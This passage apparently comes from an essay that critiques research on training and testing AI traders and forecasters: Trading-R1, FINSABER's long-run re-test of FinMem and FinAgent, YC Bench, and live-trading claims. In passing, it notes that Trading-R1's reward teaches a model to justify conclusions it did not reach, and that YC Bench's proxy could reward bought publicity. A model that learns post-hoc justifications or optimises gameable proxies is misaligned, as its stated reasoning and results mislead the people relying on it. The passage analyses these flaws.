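This would happen often even to good investors. Under the usual simple model of price movements, about a quarter of positions with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and annual volatility of 20% will fall 25% below their starting value at some point within five years. If a fund closes every position that falls that far, more than 40% of the closed positions would have been in profit at the end of the five years. The fund's records will list all the closed positions as mistakes, and a model trained on those records will learn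 to avoid similar ones.

Forced sales can spread from one investor to others. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* describes the "quant quake" of 2007, when many funds had spread their money over the same strategies and borrowed to increase their bets. Once some started selling, prices moved against the rest, who had to sell as well. Strategies that had looked safely diversified lost money together. Years of calm interim prices would have given a model very little warning of those losses.

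### Rewarding theses with one-week returns

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write investment theses, with market prices as part of the reward. The model reads 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of prices, company accounts, news and other data about a share, writes a thesis of several thousand tokens, and chooses one of five recommendations from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Training first rewards it for organising the thesis well, then for supporting its claims with quotations and sources, and finally for making the right recommendation.

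To decide which recommendation is right, Xiao and colleagues calculate the share's return over the next 3, 7 and 15 days and divide each by recent volatility. They combine the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so adjusted returns of 1, 2 and 1.5 give a signal of 1.6. The highest 15% of signals become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", and so on down to the lowest 3%, which become "strong sell".

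The weighted average of the three horizons is 7.4 days, and the system is designed to hold a share for about a week. Xiao and colleagues avoid long-term investing because they say it needs more macroeconomic foresight than current language models have. The output may resemble the grid-equipment thesis, but training rewards a paragraph about electricity demand in 2031 for its structure and sources, regardless of whether it proves true.

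The reward doesn't check whether the reasons explain the price movement either. For many of the example theses, a commercial model supplied a recommendation, and other models then wrote reasoning that could have led to it. This is a good way to teach a model what a thesis looks like, but it also teaches the model to justify a conclusion it didn't reach itself.

In a backtest from June to August 2024, Trading-R1 gained 8.08% on Nvidia shares. The paper gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.88 in its text and 2.72 in its table. If these are annualized, three months of returns place the result only 0.9 to 1.4 standard errors above zero, so neither figure is convincing. A version without the RL stages earned 7.42% on the same shares, and the table also lists its Sharpe ratio as 2.72. The paper compares Trading-R1 with other language models, so it doesn't show whether simply holding the shares would have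 earned more. The training data also covers the same companies for the nine months after the test, so some leakage is possible.

### Twenty years instead of six months

Studies of AI traders often use short tests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies whose tests ran from three months to two years, several of them on fewer than ten stocks. Researchers tended to choose famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon, whose fame comes partly from how well their shares have done.

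Li and colleagues used their testing system, FINSABER, to re-examine two AI traders, FinMem and FinAgent. They began with the six months and four of the shares for which earlier work had reported good results. FinMem's reported return on Tesla was 62%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.7. In the new runs it returned 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Differences in the underlying model and in trading costs could explain part of this gap, but a result that depends so heavily on such details isn't a reliable sign of skill.

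They then extended the test to 2004–2024. To avoid choosing known winners, they drew shares from the historical membership of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market, and made a new selection for each test period. One rule picked five companies at random, which produced 91 different companies over the two decades. Another picked shares that had recently risen, which produced 84. The table compares average Sharpe ratios with those from buying and holding the same shares.

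| Test | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random companies | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Recent risers | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Years when the index rose at least 20% | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Years when the index fell at least 20% | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

The AI traders were too cautious in good years and took too much risk in bad ones. The last row may depend almost entirely on 2008, which appears to be the only calendar year in the period with a fall that large.

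FinAgent had a higher average return than buy and hold among the recent risers, at 14% a year against 10%, but a lower Sharpe ratio. Its alpha there was 6.6 percentage points a year, which would be excellent if it were real. But the p-value was 0.345, which implies a standard error of about 7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that neither trader has genuine skill. The alpha test alone is too imprecise to establish that, since it could easily miss an advantage of several points a year. The direct comparisons with buy and hold are stronger evidence. Their p-values are 0.012 or less in the three sets of shares for which the paper reports them, though these may be too low because shares in the same year move together.

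These systems ran on models from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better. Some of the models were probably also trained on text about the events in the test, which should have helped them, but they still lost to buy and hold. FINSABER can test two decades of trading because the traders decide every day and researchers can replay each decision. For theses that last five years, two decades contain only four separate periods.

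### Scoring start-ups at Demo Day

Investors in new companies wait even longer. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) says that meaningful results, such as a sale of the company, can take 7 to 10 years. The benchmark uses Y Combinator, an American programme that funds about 200 start-ups at a time and presents them to investors three months later at Demo Day. Forecasters try to pick the companies that will have the highest scores the day before Demo Day.

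The score is a proxy built from public information. For a company that has disclosed its progress, the score starts with the largest of several weighted figures. Revenue counts in full, revenue from pilot projects counts half, and the number of active users is multiplied by 0.4. The result is then multiplied by a factor based on monthly growth, so growth of 50% a month makes the score six times as high. Only 11 of the 196 companies in the winter 2026 group had such figures. Almost all the others got a score based on how often Google's results mentioned their web address.

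A simple forecast that ranked companies by their Google mentions before the application deadline found 14 of the top 20. Much of the target is a later count of Google mentions, which makes that result less impressive. The forecast found only 6 of the 11 companies with disclosed figures. If all 11 were in the top 20, it found 8 of the other 9, whose scores came from Google mentions.

Benhenda chose the weights by judgment and plans to fit them to long-term outcomes later. Until then, a good score on the benchmark means that a forecaster can predict early attention and revenue. The score would be a risky training target, because a company can buy publicity much more easily than it can build a business that will still be valuable in ten years. The benchmark still lets developers compare forecasters every few months, and researchers can check the surrogate once today's start-ups have succeeded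 or failed.

### Claims from live trading

Live trading avoids leakage, and nobody can keep rerunning it to get a good result. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported two companies' claims about their own results. The founder of Preseen said that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. FutureSearch said that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning one designed to have a beta of about zero.

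If the Kalshi account is accurate, luck is a poor explanation. At fair odds, no betting system gives someone who starts with $35 more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million. Many people have tried to build trading bots, and those who lost their money are unlikely to report it, but there probably haven't been 57,000 attempts. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result because, he said, his AI had already taken the easiest profits and similar systems were now competing for what was left.

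The stock-market claim is harder to judge without knowing the portfolio's volatility and how long it ran. With 15% volatility over one year, a 25-point lead would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is promising but could be luck. Preseen's bot also came first in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. That result doesn't depend on the company's own reporting, though it measures forecasting rather than profit.

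Both trading claims are self-reported, and an outsider would need audited accounts before relying on either claim. Even if both are true, they show that AI systems can make money from prices that are wrong now and will soon be corrected. They provide almost no evidence about five-year theses.

### Are markets an ideal place to train?

Some people see markets as the best training environment available. JonLuca argues in *Markets as the ultimate RL environment* that developers of other systems have to invent a reward, whereas a market already provides one in money. Other traders are always looking for mistakes to exploit, so an agent can't keep succeeding with the same trick. Language models can also sound right without being right, and markets penalise that. He argues that a model trained on markets has to learn "what was true enough to move money", whereas a model trained on text learns what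 people said.

This is a serious argument, because a persuasive paragraph can raise the rating analysts give but not the profit from a small trade. JonLuca also accepts that prices are very noisy, but he still judges a policy a success if the account balance rises after adjusting for risk and a failure if it falls. That is only reasonable after enough independent decisions. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 does worse than government bills in about 31% of years and in about 13% of five-year periods.

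The argument holds best for decisions that take minutes or hours. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to sell 100,000 shares within an hour. Selling quickly pushes the price down, and selling slowly risks a fall in price before the agent has finished. The reward is the price the agent receives, minus penalties for moving the market and for the risk of holding unsold shares. The result arrives within the hour and is closely related to what the agent did, and the agent can try again with the next order.

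At the other extreme, Halperin and colleagues mention a hedge whose value may become clear only in a crisis months later. They suggest that long-term decisions about how to divide a portfolio may suit *model-based* RL, where the agent learns a model of the market and uses it to plan. This approach needs fewer real outcomes, but the model's errors can build up as the agent plans further ahead, much as they do in simulated hindsight.

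Daily and weekly trading falls in between. A system that makes many separate bets can gather enough evidence in a few years, and a very good one in months. But its advantage may not last that long. Capital Gains points out that every trade on a signal makes the signal weaker. If a large, careless sale usually pushes a price down 1%, a trader who buys when it is down 0.5% earns a profit and removes half the pattern from the data. Others can then copy the trade and buy slightly earlier.

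Its example includes an advantage with a 20% chance of being copied each year. The chance that nobody copies it is about 72% over the 18 months needed to confirm a daily signal. Over the 15 years needed to confirm a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, that chance falls to 3.5%, so the slower strategy will probably stop working before it can be confirmed.

A market is therefore a good source of rewards for decisions that settle within hours or days, and a usable one over weeks if the system makes enough independent bets. Over longer periods, an accurate price is still a useful outcome to record, but it arrives too rarely to train on. An agent learning to sell shares could complete about 1,500 one-hour orders in a single stock each year, while the investor with the grid-equipment thesis will get one result, in November 2031.
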